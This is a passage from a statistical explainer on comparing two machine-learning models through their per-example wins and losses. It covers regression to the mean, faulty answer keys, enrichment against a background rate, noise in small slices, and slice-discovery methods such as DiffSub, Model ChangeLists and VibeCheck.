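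The ranking stayed nearly the same across five repetitions with fresh prompts and answers, while rankings from randomly chosen cases varied much more. This is better evidence of stability than a comparison of nested values of *k*. Luo and colleagues also found that the ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2, an established test, and argue that fixed benchmarks may overstate how well some models handle new material.

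The best reward model agreed with the judge on 91.6% of its cases and the worst on 24.9%, but these rates don't measure accuracy on all prompts. The ten rates average 49.9%, as expected when the two models being compared have opposite preferences in nearly every case and the judge can agree with only one of them. A reward model that is right on 95% of all prompts could still rank last if the other nine are right on 97%. Luo and colleagues also note that the judge may be biased and that the number of model pairs grows with the square of the number of models.

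### What pruned image networks forget

The classifiers in the MAD competition were each a single trained network, so some of the selected photographs may reflect one lucky or unlucky training run. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) dealt with this by training many copies. They studied pruning, which sets a share of a network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to zero so that the network is smaller and takes less computation to run. Removing half of the weights from a standard ImageNet classifier lowered its accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%. The team wanted to know which images accounted for this drop.

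*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* compares 30 unpruned networks with 30 networks trained at each level of pruning. At each level, it selects a test image if the pruned networks' most common label differs from the unpruned networks' most common label. This rule doesn't use the correct labels, and a single odd training run rarely changes the result. It selected 1,819 of the 50,000 ImageNet test images with 30% of the weights removed, and 5,136 with 90% removed.

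The team then showed 85 volunteers a random set of 1,230 images in shuffled order, balanced between images the rule had selected and images it had not. The volunteers did not know which were which. They answered yes/no questions about each image, such as whether the label was accurate, whether the image showed a single object, and whether the candidate labels were very close in meaning.

| What the volunteers reported | Selected images | Other images |
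|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Several objects | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Fine-grained class, such as rock crab or fiddler crab | 43.55% | 8.9% |
| Abstract depiction, such as a cartoon | 5.76% | 3.43% |
| Corrupted image, such as motion blur or added text | 13.72% | 14.37% |

With about 615 images in each group, the first three differences are each more than five standard errors. The difference for abstract depictions is about two, so it could easily be chance. Corrupted images were no more common among the selected ones, even though the smaller network does struggle with them. When the team added strong artificial noise of one type to the test images, accuracy was 42.23% without pruning and 25.29% with 90% of the weights removed. Reading the extremes can reveal a problem only if the test set contains enough examples of it and the problem is strong enough in them.

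The blind coding makes the three large differences convincing as descriptions of the selected images, but they are weaker evidence of what pruning does. The selected images were already hard. An unpruned network was right on only 39.81% of those selected at the 90% level, compared with 81.20% of the others. The rule also doesn't separate images that pruning caused the networks to misclassify from images that it caused them to classify correctly. Two groups of 30 unpruned networks would also differ in their most common label on some images that were close calls. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 left accuracy practically unchanged at 76.65%, yet the rule selected 2,019 images, more than for 30% pruning. This suggests that many of the images selected at light pruning were close calls that had little to do with the missing weights.

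### Large margins shrink on a second run

If two models each have a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, one run of each will produce about 250 apparent wins for the first model, 250 apparent losses and 500 ties. If the analyst runs both models again, only about 62 of the 250 wins will be wins again. About 62 will be losses and the rest ties, so the average margin of those 250 questions will fall from +1 to about 0. This is regression to the mean. Examples chosen because a noisy measurement was extreme will, on average, be less extreme the next time.

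On a real test set, some of the new model's wins reflect real differences and others are luck. Suppose that on 100 of the 1,000 questions, the baseline is right 10% of the time and the new model 90%, while on the other 900 each model is right half the time. The first run gives about 81 real wins and 225 lucky ones, so about a quarter of the list is real. If the analyst keeps only the questions that the new model also wins in a second run, about 66 real wins and 56 lucky ones remain, so more than half of the list is real.

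More runs reduce the problem but do not remove it, because the analyst is still picking the highest of many noisy values. After ten runs of each model on the original 1,000 questions, where the models are evenly matched, about six questions would still show a margin of +0.6 or more. The margins used for ranking should therefore not also be used to estimate the size of the differences. Fresh runs of the selected examples give unbiased estimates.

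Luck on this scale is common. In *Escalate on Failure* (2026), about a third of a set of coding exercises switched between solved and unsolved from one run of the same model to the next. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on small open models in which a single run missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not. A retest can also overturn an overall difference between two models. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) repeated two comparisons between model versions, each of which had used only one run of the older model. The gap between Anthropic's Sonnet models held, though that retest covered fewer problems than planned, and the gap between its Opus models did not.

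Sorting by margin also favours examples on which the baseline did badly, because the margin subtracts the baseline's score. *Beyond the Mean* reports that after an update, accuracy mostly rose on questions where it had been low and mostly fell on questions where it had been high. Part of this is unavoidable, because a success rate of zero cannot fall. But one family of models got worse in physics and better in law while another did the reverse, and regression to the mean would not produce opposite patterns by subject.

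### Some wins and losses come from the answer key

A photograph with a wrong label can still have a small margin. If both models name the true object, both are marked wrong and the photograph is a tie. If the baseline repeats the label's mistake and the new model names the true object, the photograph counts as a loss for the new model, even though its answer is right.

*Doc2CI* (2026), for example, studies models that write configuration files for automated software testing. It examines inputs on which the best model matched the reference answer closely and the worst hardly at all. In 51 of 86 such cases (59%), the reference was only a small fragment of a file. The top-scoring model had reproduced the fragment, while lower-scoring ones had written a complete and often valid file around it. Only 18 cases involved a broken output.

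Automatic tests can cause the same trouble. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 software repair tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers checked each task, and 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair under another name failed. OpenAI selected these tasks by one model's failures, not by the margin between two models, but in a comparison, such a fault gives a model a win if it guesses the name and the other doesn't.

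A flawed task can also turn into a win because a model has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one its reasoning referred to release notes that introduced the parameter the tests required. Such tasks would rank at the top of a list of wins. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the endorsement after finding that roughly 30% of its tasks were flawed too, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

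The scoring rule can produce a whole group of losses. On IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5. The gap was 0.04 points under a looser rule that doesn't penalize differences in formatting.

Removing faulty labels can bias the comparison unless analysts check every group equally. If an analyst who favours the new model reads only its 600 losses in the invented test set and removes 60 as mislabelled, the gap rises from 2.0 to 2.6 points although neither model has changed. A blind check of the wins, the losses and the control avoids this.

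### The extremes do not represent the dataset

Reading the top 100 wins and the top 100 losses makes the models look evenly matched, though the hypothetical test set has 800 wins and 600 losses. A more serious problem is that a property can appear in most of the examples with the largest margins yet account for much less of the total difference.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) reports figures for two language models, Kimi and DeepSeek, that rated the same texts for faithfulness to their source data. The ratings differed by the maximum of four points in 3,337 cases. Upper Sorbian, a Slavic minority language spoken in Germany, made up a quarter of the data but 79.8% of those cases. Its share falls to 44.5% when differences of all sizes are added up, so someone reading only the extremes would miss that more than half of the total comes from the other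 languages.

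## Describing the selected examples by shared properties

An analyst who has looked through 100 wins, 100 losses and a control sample of the invented photographs may think the wins are darker. To test that impression, the analyst first has to turn it into a property defined clearly enough that two people would give the same answer for nearly every photograph.

### What makes a good property

A good property is simple. "Taken at night" is a single condition, and anyone can picture the photographs it covers. "Taken at night, indoors, with a flash, of an animal smaller than a cat" combines four conditions, and by adding enough of them an analyst can describe almost any handful of photographs, even one grouped by chance.

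People can disagree about even a simple property, so it helps to have two of them label the same sample separately. The share of matching labels is misleadingly high when the property is rare. Suppose each person marks 10% of the photographs as containing a reflection, and they agree on 90% of all photographs. If they each marked 10% at random, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the largest possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

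The analyst should choose a property's exact definition before checking how well it separates wins from losses. For example, "dark" could mean an average brightness below 30% or below 40%, and an analyst who tries both and keeps whichever separates them better has tuned the property to these particular wins. The idea for a property can still come from reading the wins.

The analyst also needs a value of the property for every example. If they record darkness only for the 100 wins at the top of the list, they can't tell whether 30 dark photographs is a lot. At ten seconds each, labelling all 10,000 photographs by hand takes about 28 hours, so analysts usually rely on camera data or an automatic labeller and check a sample by hand.

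Finally, whoever assigns the property should not know which model won, for the same reason that the volunteers in the pruning study saw the images in shuffled order. This also applies to software, because a language model that is told the new model won on an example can nearly always generate an explanation.

### Properties of the input and properties of the outputs

The length of a question, the true class of an object and its size in the picture are properties of the input. They are the same for both models, and a team can know most of them in advance and use those to decide which model should handle a new photograph. Answer length, tone and reported confidence are properties of the output, so each example has two values for each of these, one per model.

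Using one model's output to choose a slice can create a gap between two equally accurate models. Suppose a new model and a baseline are each right on 80% of the photographs, and each is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. If the analyst selects the photographs on which the new model reports 95% confidence, it will be right on 95% of them. The baseline makes some different mistakes, so it might be right on only 88% of the same photographs. Selecting by the baseline's confidence would favor the baseline in the same way.

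An output property is more useful when expressed as a difference between two answers to the same question, such as which one is longer. This difference can suggest why a judge prefers one model, as when Ayyagari's judges favoured longer answers, but it doesn't identify the questions on which that model is better.

### Searching a table of recorded properties

If the dataset comes with a table of properties, such as time of day, weather and object size, software can search the table for slices with unusual margins.

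#### A tree that splits on performance

A decision tree describes the selected examples by repeatedly splitting the data by its properties. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson, 2025) uses trees to find groups of cases on which a single model performs unusually well or badly. The method works with any measure that summarizes performance on a group in one number, so an analyst comparing two models can use the average margin.

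The algorithm starts with all the photographs in one group. It tries every possible cut on every property, such as an object width above or below 50 pixels, and scores each cut by the squared difference between the two groups' average margins, divided by the variance of that difference. It makes the cut with the highest score, then repeats the process inside each new group. In the invented test set, a cut that produced two halves with gaps of 3 points and 1 point would have a score of 0.02² / (2 × 0.14 / 5,000), or about 7.

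If two groups do not differ, a cut chosen in advance scores above 3.84 only one time in twenty. The best of several hundred cuts will do so much more often, so the first tree is usually far too large. The algorithm prunes it by setting a fixed penalty per split and removing branches whose splits score less, on average, than the penalty. It chooses the penalty by growing trees on most of the data and scoring them on the rest. The analyst then estimates the gap in each final group from examples not used to build the tree. Zhang and colleagues warn that estimates from the tree-building data are likely to be biased, because the algorithm chose the groups for their extreme values.

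The tree is easy to read because a short list of conditions defines each final group. But the algorithm splits the data on one property at a time. Suppose the new model is better on cats indoors and dogs outdoors, and worse by the same amount on cats outdoors and dogs indoors. If the four groups are the same size, splitting by animal or location alone shows no difference, and the tree may never find the pattern. Small changes in the data can also change a single tree considerably. An average over many trees is steadier, but it gives only an estimate for each example, not a list of groups.

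#### A classifier trained on the disagreements

A team may also want to compare models without knowing how either one works, which is common when different groups in a company build and test them. *Learning-From-Disagreement* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for this developed at the payments company Visa. Each model scores every case, for example by how likely a merchant is to be a restaurant.

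They rank the cases by each model's score and count the top few per cent as "captured" by that model. They keep only the cases that exactly one model captured and split these into real restaurants, which the model was right to capture, and other merchants, which it captured by mistake. For each group, they train a small classifier to predict which model captured the case, using properties that people familiar with the data have proposed. They interpret the classifier with SHAP, which splits each prediction into contributions from the individual properties. A plot of these contributions shows, for example, which model a high value of a property points towards.

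The team tried this on about 3.8 million merchants with two and a half years of transactions and 70 proposed properties. In one comparison, a tree-based model had the higher AUC (the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one), while a recurrent network, which processes a history step by step, had the better log loss, so neither was clearly better on average. Where the models disagreed, the recurrent network was more likely to recognise restaurants with many active days, and the tree-based model those with few. The recurrent network also did better than a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, on merchants with approved payments on fewer than 730 of the 912 days. In that group, it flagged more of the real restaurants and fewer of the other merchants as restaurants.

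A second application, on a public dataset of 40 million advertisement views, shows why the true answers matter. On websites with high click rates, a recurrent network captured more of the views that led to clicks than a tree-based model did, but it also captured more of the views that did not. It was giving high scores to all views on those sites, and an analyst who had looked only at the real clicks would have mistaken this for a strength.

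The choice of properties matters more than their number. In an experiment with 168 properties of the advertisement views, five good ones were enough to train a good classifier, while 28 poor ones were not. Ranking properties is also difficult. In one merchant comparison, the average approved payment ranked first because its contributions were large, even though they had no consistent direction and its values were nearly the same on both sides.

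Wang and colleagues tested their rankings by combining two advertising models, with weights that depended on the 15 top-ranked properties. On a held-out final day of data, the best combination had an AUC of 0.747, compared with 0.740 for the better single model. This suggests that the properties indicate where each model is stronger, but they didn't test a plain average of the two models, which might also have beaten both single models.

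Because the classifier is trained only on disagreements, it can miss a slice with a large gap. In the invented test set, it would learn from the 800 wins and 600 losses and ignore the 8,600 ties. Suppose that in some slice the new model wins on 16% of the photographs and loses on 12%. The gap there is 4 points, twice the overall gap. But wins make up 57% of the disagreements both in the slice and in the whole test set, so the classifier would not pick out the slice.

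#### Rules for where error rates diverge

In *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, Xu and Vreeken (2026) present DiffSub, a program that searches directly for rules combining properties, such as "object width between *a* and *b*, and brightness between *c* and *d*". They designed it to compare any two populations, such as men and women, and it can also compare two models' results.

DiffSub scores a rule by measuring how much the two outcomes differ inside the slice, multiplying this by a factor that favours large slices, and subtracting a penalty if the outcomes inside the slice still depend heavily on other properties. Without the size factor, the search would tend to return tiny groups with extreme differences. When both models run on the same examples, the factor is the slice's share of the data raised to a small power. With a power of 0.2, which is in the range that worked well in tests,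 a slice with 10% of the data keeps 63% of its score and one with 1% keeps 40%.

The program begins with blurred limits, so an example near the edge counts as partly inside the slice. It adjusts the limits step by step to raise the score and gradually sharpens them. The analyst therefore doesn't have to divide brightness or size into bands beforehand.

Xu and Vreeken compared two classifiers on Adult, a dataset of US census records used to predict whether a person has a high income. The classifiers were logistic regression, which adds up weighted properties, and gradient boosting, which combines many small trees. DiffSub returned the subgroup of people without a PhD whose capital gains were between 2,609 and 95,725 dollars. Logistic regression was wrong on 20% of them and gradient boosting on 3%. Two thirds of the subgroup had high incomes, compared with a quarter of the whole dataset, and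 Xu and Vreeken conclude that the simpler model performs poorly where incomes differ sharply from the overall pattern.

Searching for differences between two models can find different examples than searching for hard ones. On hospital records of COVID-19 patients, a standard subgroup tool found younger patients without certain serious illnesses, who died less often and whose death rates differed little between men and women. DiffSub found a group of patients with diabetes in which men died much more often than women, although the group's overall death rate was not high. Similarly, a standard search on a model's errors would favour blurred photographs that both models get wrong.

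DiffSub finds one slice at a time. To find another, the analyst removes the first from the data and reruns the search. Xu and Vreeken describe the slices as hypotheses that need outside confirmation. Like the tree and the disagreement classifier, DiffSub can use only properties that someone has already recorded.

### Model ChangeLists: finding slices in unlabelled images

Few photographs come labelled with properties such as "black and white" or "person skiing". In *Model ChangeLists*, Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024) looked for slices with shared properties like these in the images themselves. They wanted to know what had changed in six updates to commercial AI services, whose providers gave customers little detail. Microsoft's release note for one update mentioned only "general performance and AI quality improvements".

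| Service | Versions compared | Change in average score | Share of margin variance that the slices explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Computer Vision | November 2020 and February 2022 | +1.2 points | 5.3% |
| Google Cloud Vision | November 2020 and February 2022 | +0.7 points | 12.4% |
| EveryPixel | November 2020 and February 2022 | −0.5 points | 16.7% |
| OpenAI Text Davinci | March and November 2022 | +3.8 points | Not given |
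| Cohere XLarge | June and November 2022 | +2.3 points | Not given |
| AI21 Jurassic-1 Grande | May and November 2022 | +5.9 points | Not given |

The first three services tag images. Each example pairs an image with a category, such as "horse", and the service is right if it reports correctly whether the image contains one. The test had about 1.58 million pairs and 1,203 categories. The other three services are language models, which answered 4,470 questions. Their F1 score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer.

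The averages changed little, but many individual results changed. The two versions of Google's service disagreed on about 3% of all pairs, and on more than 10% of the pairs in which the image contained the category. OpenAI's score rose on 21.2% of the questions and fell on 14%.

#### From images to named slices

The method starts by turning each image into an embedding with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP places pictures with similar content close together, and it places a written phrase near the pictures it describes. The team then fitted a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of *k* overlapping clusters. Each cluster has a typical position and spread among the embeddings, and typical rates at which the old and new versions make mistakes. The fitting procedure looks for the clusters that make the observed data most probable, by maximising

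$$\sum_{i} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(\ell_i^{\text{old}} \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\ell_i^{\text{new}} \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

In this formula, *S<sub>j</sub>* is a cluster, *z<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding of example *i*, and the two *ℓ* terms record whether each version got that example wrong. The exponent γ sets how much the errors count relative to the image content. When γ is zero, the clusters depend only on what the images look like. A high γ gives clusters that account for more of the difference between the versions, but the images in each cluster have less in common.

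To name a cluster, the software picks, from phrases written by a language model, the ones whose embeddings lie closest to the cluster's centre. A person then looks at the images and corrects the name. Next, the person labels a sample to estimate precision, which is the share of the slice that fits the name, and recall, which is the share of all fitting images in the dataset that the slice contains.

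Recall is harder to estimate. Of the more than a million images outside a slice, only a few dozen may fit its name, so a random sample would probably contain none of them. The team used CLIP to rank images by how well they match the name, sampled the higher-ranked ones more often, and corrected for the uneven sampling. If a slice fits its name badly, the analyst can train a new classifier on the hand labels and redraw the slice.

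The clusters worked less well for questions, which often didn't fit the name of their cluster, so the team used the clusters only as a source of ideas. To build the biology slice, for example, they had a language model decide whether each of the 4,470 questions was about biology. This procedure meets the requirements for a good property because it labels every question and doesn't depend on which version did better.

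#### What the slices showed

The team found more than 110 image slices and tested whether each service's accuracy on them had changed, correcting for the number of slices. They found 63 significant declines, 52 of them larger than 5 points. The paper's abstract describes all 63 as cases where the update improved the service overall. That can't be true of any decline on EveryPixel, which became slightly less accurate overall.

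Google's service improved on average, but its accuracy at tagging people fell by 17.7 points in black-and-white photographs, 20.8 points when the person was skiing or snowboarding, and 40.9 points when the person was playing baseball. The drop on black-and-white photographs would matter a great deal to a newspaper that uses the service to search its archive. Microsoft's service, which had the largest average gain of the three, became more than 10 points worse at tagging horses in old black-and-white photographs. It also became worse at tagging cats, while EveryPixel improved on cats near windows, in bathrooms and on keyboards.

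Google's accuracy on the slice named "stop signs" fell by more than 60 points, but the decline on stop signs in general was probably smaller. The slice has a precision of 0.95 but a recall of only 0.63, so it leaves out more than a third of the stop signs. Because the mixture model used the two versions' errors to form the slice, the signs it left out may be ones on which the service did not get worse. If accuracy on those signs did not change, the decline over all stop signs would be about 38 points, which would still be serious for a service that tags street scenes.

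The team reported precision and recall for 15 image slices. Both were high for horses in old photographs (1.00 and 0.97) and people skiing (0.98 and 0.96). The 15 slices do not include people in black-and-white photographs, so it is harder to tell how well the 17.7-point decline describes such photographs as a whole.

The results for the language models are much weaker. OpenAI's new version gained 15 points on geography questions and lost 5 on basketball questions, but the basketball slice has only 57 questions. The margins on the full set have a standard deviation above 0.3. If the basketball margins vary about as much, their average has a standard error of at least about 4 points. None of the 11 declines on the question slices was statistically significant.

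#### Why the slices explain so little

Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how much of the disagreement their image slices accounted for by fitting a linear regression that predicted each example's margin from the slices it belonged to. The regression explained between 5.3% and 16.7% of the variance. They call this a tiny fraction and take it as a sign that they missed many slices.

That is probably part of the reason, but slices normally explain a low share of the variance in right/wrong margins. If a slice contains a share *w* of the examples and its gap differs by *d* from the gap elsewhere, it explains *w*(1 − *w*)*d*² of the variance. For example, a slice with a fifth of the examples and a gap 10 points above the rest explains 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.0016, which is about 1% of a margin variance of 0.14. Still, a 10-point difference across a fifth of the data would matter to almost any user.

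Chance also limits the share that can be explained. If retraining noise contributed 0.05 of the 0.14, as in the earlier example, even a perfect list of general properties could explain only about 64%. However, the reported shares may be too high, because the mixture model had already used the errors that the regression then tried to explain. *Model ChangeLists* does not describe a holdout set that could be used to check this.

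Despite these gaps, the reports seem useful to their intended readers. Eyuboglu and colleagues showed a report to eight professionals who build or use such services, and all eight said that this kind of report could persuade them to keep an old version.

### Asking a language model what differs

No fixed list of properties covers all the ways free-text answers vary. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to propose the differences and other models to measure them.

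In the standard set-up, GPT-4o read 20 prompts, five at a time, with both models' answers to each, and proposed scales on which the answers differed, such as "formal" to "friendly". The program merged the proposals into a shorter list. For each pair of answers in a separate set, two cheaper models then judged which answer was further along each scale. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted as undecided if its verdict changed. The program dropped scales on which the judges' agreement (kappa) was below 0.2 or the two models hardly differed. It then used the remaining scales to train one simple classifier to guess which model had written which answer and another to guess which answer people preferred. Pairs that the first classifier got wrong went back to GPT-4o for new proposals, for three rounds in total.

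The main test used real conversations in which people had compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, all leading models in 2024. VibeCheck's ten best scales described Llama as friendlier, funnier, less likely to comment on ethics and more likely to use bold type. Llama's answer could be identified from these scales 80% of the time, compared with 72% for ten generic scales that GPT-4o had written as a baseline. But both sets predicted people's preferences about equally well, at around 60%, where guessing would give 50%. VibeCheck's scales therefore added little to an explanation of why people preferred one model over another.

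On school-competition mathematics, the team kept only the problems that both GPT-4o and Llama 3 405B had solved, so correctness could not explain a preference for either model's solutions. AI judges preferred GPT-4o's solutions in 76% of cases. Llama's solutions were more conversational and explained every step at length. The scales predicted the preferred solution 73% of the time. Keeping only problems that both models solved is useful for studying output properties in general, because a difference in style often comes with a difference in accuracy.

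To check the proposals against human ones, the team ran VibeCheck on answers by GPT-3.5 and by people, for which 200 annotators had already listed the main differences. VibeCheck found most of them, but it missed that GPT-3.5 sometimes made up facts and that GPT-3.5 stuck to the literal question while people strayed from it. Detecting invented facts requires knowing the truth, which a model that is given only five pairs of answers may not know.

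Dunlap and colleagues also report that separate runs can produce different scales and that the inexpensive judges are often wrong. In the main test, one of the two judges was Llama 3 70B, which was also one of the models being compared. A scale that predicts preference may not cause it, since an accurate answer may also seem more engaging.

### Text that one model predicts better

Language models can also be compared on text that neither wrote, by measuring the probability each gives to every word. The shared properties then describe the input text. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) searched about 80 million words of web pages, books, code, encyclopaedia articles and academic papers for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another.

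The researchers represented each word by 768 numbers that capture its meaning in context, plus the probabilities that the two models gave it. They trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild these 770 numbers from a dictionary of 3,000 features, using an average of about 50 per word. Each feature therefore tends to stand for one recurring pattern. They gave the two probabilities 70% of the total weight because two numbers out of 770 could otherwise have had little effect on the features.

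For each feature, the researchers collected the words that activated it most strongly, up to 50. They kept the feature if the typical difference between the models' probabilities was above 0.1, or if one probability was typically more than 2.7 times the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then described each group of words and checked its description in a second pass, and the researchers corrected or discarded descriptions that did not fit.

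The larger versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, two families of open models, were better than the smaller ones at archaic spellings and dialect. The chat version of the smaller Llama model predicted text much worse overall than the original, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts each word on average) of 13.9 against 9.9. Yet it was better on 17 of the 26 features that separated the two, including many in storytelling and common phrases. Comparing Llama with OLMo at the same size gave the most features of any comparison, although their perplexities differed by less than 0.1.

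These features show where a difference exists but not how general it is, because the researchers used the probabilities to help form each group and then kept only groups with a large difference. For example, a feature described as "exclamation marks after emotional statements" contains 50 or fewer such exclamation marks on which one model did better. That model might do no better on other exclamation marks after emotional statements.

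Tjuatja and Neubig had the larger Llama and OLMo models write freely and counted eight strings, such as tabs and commas, that the features had linked to one model or the other. For six of the eight, the expected model used the string significantly more often, but only three of these differences would remain significant after a correction for eight tests. The check is also limited because it measures the models' own writing, while the features describe what the models predict well, so a failed check would not have refuted a feature.

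### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tree on margins, after Zhang and colleagues | A table of properties and a margin for each example | Properties that matter only in combination |
| Learning-From-Disagreement | Two models' scores, true answers and proposed properties | Slices where wins and losses rise together |
| DiffSub | A table of properties and both models' results | Every slice after the first, unless the analyst repeats the search |
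| Model ChangeLists | Embeddings, both models' errors and some hand labelling | Differences that the embeddings don't capture |
| VibeCheck | Pairs of answers, a model to propose scales and models to judge them | Differences that require knowledge of the facts |
| BehaviorBox | The probability each model gives to every word | Differences in tasks other than predicting text |

For a dataset with good records, the tree takes the least effort to try first, and DiffSub is a sensible addition if combinations of properties seem likely. The other methods are worth the extra effort when the relevant property is missing from the table. For images, the choice of embedding then matters a great deal. CLIP recognises objects and scenes well, but if it gives a photograph and a slightly blurred copy almost the same embedding, no clustering of its embeddings will reveal that one model performs badly on blurred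 images.

A tree or a rule defines exactly which examples belong to a slice, so anyone can apply it to a new photograph without running either model. Someone has to name a cluster or an autoencoder feature afterwards, and the group may contain only the members of the named category on which the models happened to differ. In that case, the analyst should define the name as a new property and relabel the whole dataset without looking at either model's results. "People in black-and-white photographs" would then cover every such photograph in the test set, including those on which the update changed nothing.

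## Checking a pattern against the make-up of the dataset

Once every photograph has a value for a property, the analyst can calculate two percentages that are easy to confuse. The first is the share of wins that have the property, which a person reading the wins will notice. The second is the share of photographs with the property that are wins. In the invented test set, 60% of the wins show a small object, but only 8% of the photographs of small objects are wins.

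A property's enrichment among the wins is its share of the wins divided by its background rate (its share of the whole dataset). An enrichment of 1 means the property is as common among the wins as in the whole dataset. Enrichment among the losses works the same way, and the analyst needs both.

| Property | Photographs | Wins | Losses | Background rate | Enrichment among wins | Enrichment among losses | Gap inside the slice | Gap outside |
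|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small object | 6,000 | 480 | 360 | 60% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Cluttered scene | 2,000 | 320 | 280 | 20% | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Night | 1,000 | 155 | 45 | 10% | 1.94 | 0.75 | 11.0 points | 1.0 point |

About 60 of 100 random wins will be small objects, but this is not evidence that the new model is especially good at them, because small objects also make up 60% of the losses and 60% of the test set. The new model's lead is the same 2.0 points on large objects.

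Clutter is associated with more disagreement between the two models, but it doesn't explain the gap between them. Cluttered scenes are twice as common among the wins as in the test set, and they are even more over-represented among the losses. The models disagree on 30% of cluttered photographs and 10% of the others, but the gap is 2.0 points in both groups.

The enrichments convert directly into a gap. Wins make up 8% of the test set, so the win rate inside a slice is 8% times the enrichment among wins. Losses make up 6%, so

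$$\text{gap in slice} = 0.08 \times E_{\text{wins}} - 0.06 \times E_{\text{losses}}$$

For clutter this gives 16% − 14% = 2 points, and for night 15.5% − 4.5% = 11 points. The two properties are almost equally enriched among the wins, so the difference between these results comes from the losses.

Comparing the wins with the losses while ignoring the ties can also mislead. Clutter appears in 40% of the wins and 47% of the losses, which suggests that it favours the baseline, but the gap between the models is the same with or without clutter. The new model does win a smaller share of the disagreements in cluttered scenes, 53% against 60% elsewhere. That difference matters to someone who runs both models and has to decide which to trust when they differ, but the gap is more relevant to deciding whether to replace one model with the other.

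Night photographs are 10% of the test set but account for 110 of the 200 net wins, or 55% of the overall gap. They are also clearly overrepresented among the 800 total wins. If night had nothing to do with winning, about 80 of those wins would be night photographs, give or take 8, but 155 are. A sample of only 20 wins would be much weaker evidence, since it would contain two night photographs on average at the background rate, and four or more about 13% of the time. Whether the 10-point difference between night and day could be chance requires a separate test.

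### Choosing the right background

Biologists use the same calculation to find which groups of genes are over-represented among the genes that respond to a treatment. The result depends on which genes count as the background. A laboratory method detects only some genes in any given tissue, and the background should contain only those genes, because the others can't appear on the list of responding genes. Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, examined 197 such analyses from articles published in 2019. Only eight described an appropriate background. When the team reran the calculation on seven datasets with every known gene as the background, the lists of significant gene groups overlapped with the correct ones by only 44% on average.

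The same mistake is easy to make with models. The maximum discrepancy competition, for example, discarded photographs on which either classifier was unsure. Suppose an analyst does this with the invented test set and keeps 6,000 photographs, 300 of them taken at night. Of the 500 remaining wins, 40 are night photographs. The enrichment is 8% / 10% = 0.8 against the full test set, which makes night look like a weakness of the new model, but it is 8% / 5% = 1.6 against the photographs that could have been selected. Missing records cause the same problem, so if a third of the photographs have no time stamp, they should be left out of both the background and the wins.

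### Small slices crowd both ends of a ranking

An analyst with hundreds of properties will want to rank the slices by gap. The margin in the invented test set has a standard deviation of 0.37, so the gap on a slice of *n* photographs has a standard error of 0.37 / √*n*, which is 7.4 points for 25 photographs and 0.74 points for 2,500.

Suppose the analyst divides the 10,000 photographs at random into 200 slices of 25 and two slices of 2,500. Any differences between the slices are then due to chance. The highest gap among the small slices will typically be above 20 points and the lowest below −15, while both large slices will have gaps close to 2, so the slices at the top and bottom of the ranking will all be small.

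*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) shows how expensive this can be. In the 1990s and 2000s, American foundations paid to split up large schools, partly because small schools were so common among the best performers. Wainer and Harris Zwerling looked at the average fifth-grade scores of 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. The smallest 3% of schools made up six of the 50 best, four times the number expected, and nine of the 50 worst, six times the number expected. Like cluttered photographs, small schools were overrepresented at both ends, because their averages rest on fewer pupils and so vary more. Across all the schools, average fifth-grade scores barely changed with school size. In eleventh grade, larger schools did better, which Wainer attributes to their wider range of classes and specialist teachers.

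Making schools smaller may still help. MDRC's *Small Schools* cites later research in which graduation rates rose at small schools in New York and Chicago. But the ranking was the wrong evidence, since it would have looked much the same whether or not size helped. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives the pattern from unequal noise alone, so we should expect it in any ranking that mixes small and large groups.

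The most common protection is a minimum slice size. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a toolbox for testing medical imaging models, lets the user set one. It then selects which groups to display by combining each group's rank on the size of the difference with its rank on the p-value, so a huge gap in a tiny group no longer automatically comes first. However, *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) warns that removing small groups may further marginalise people who already get little attention. It also shows that the usual summaries of how much performance differs between groups are too high because they count sampling noise as real difference. For example, the measured gaps of the 200 random slices would have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, although the true gaps are identical.

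An analyst can instead keep the small slices and pull their estimates towards the average, in proportion to how noisy they are. Wainer credits this idea to what he calls Kelley's equation:

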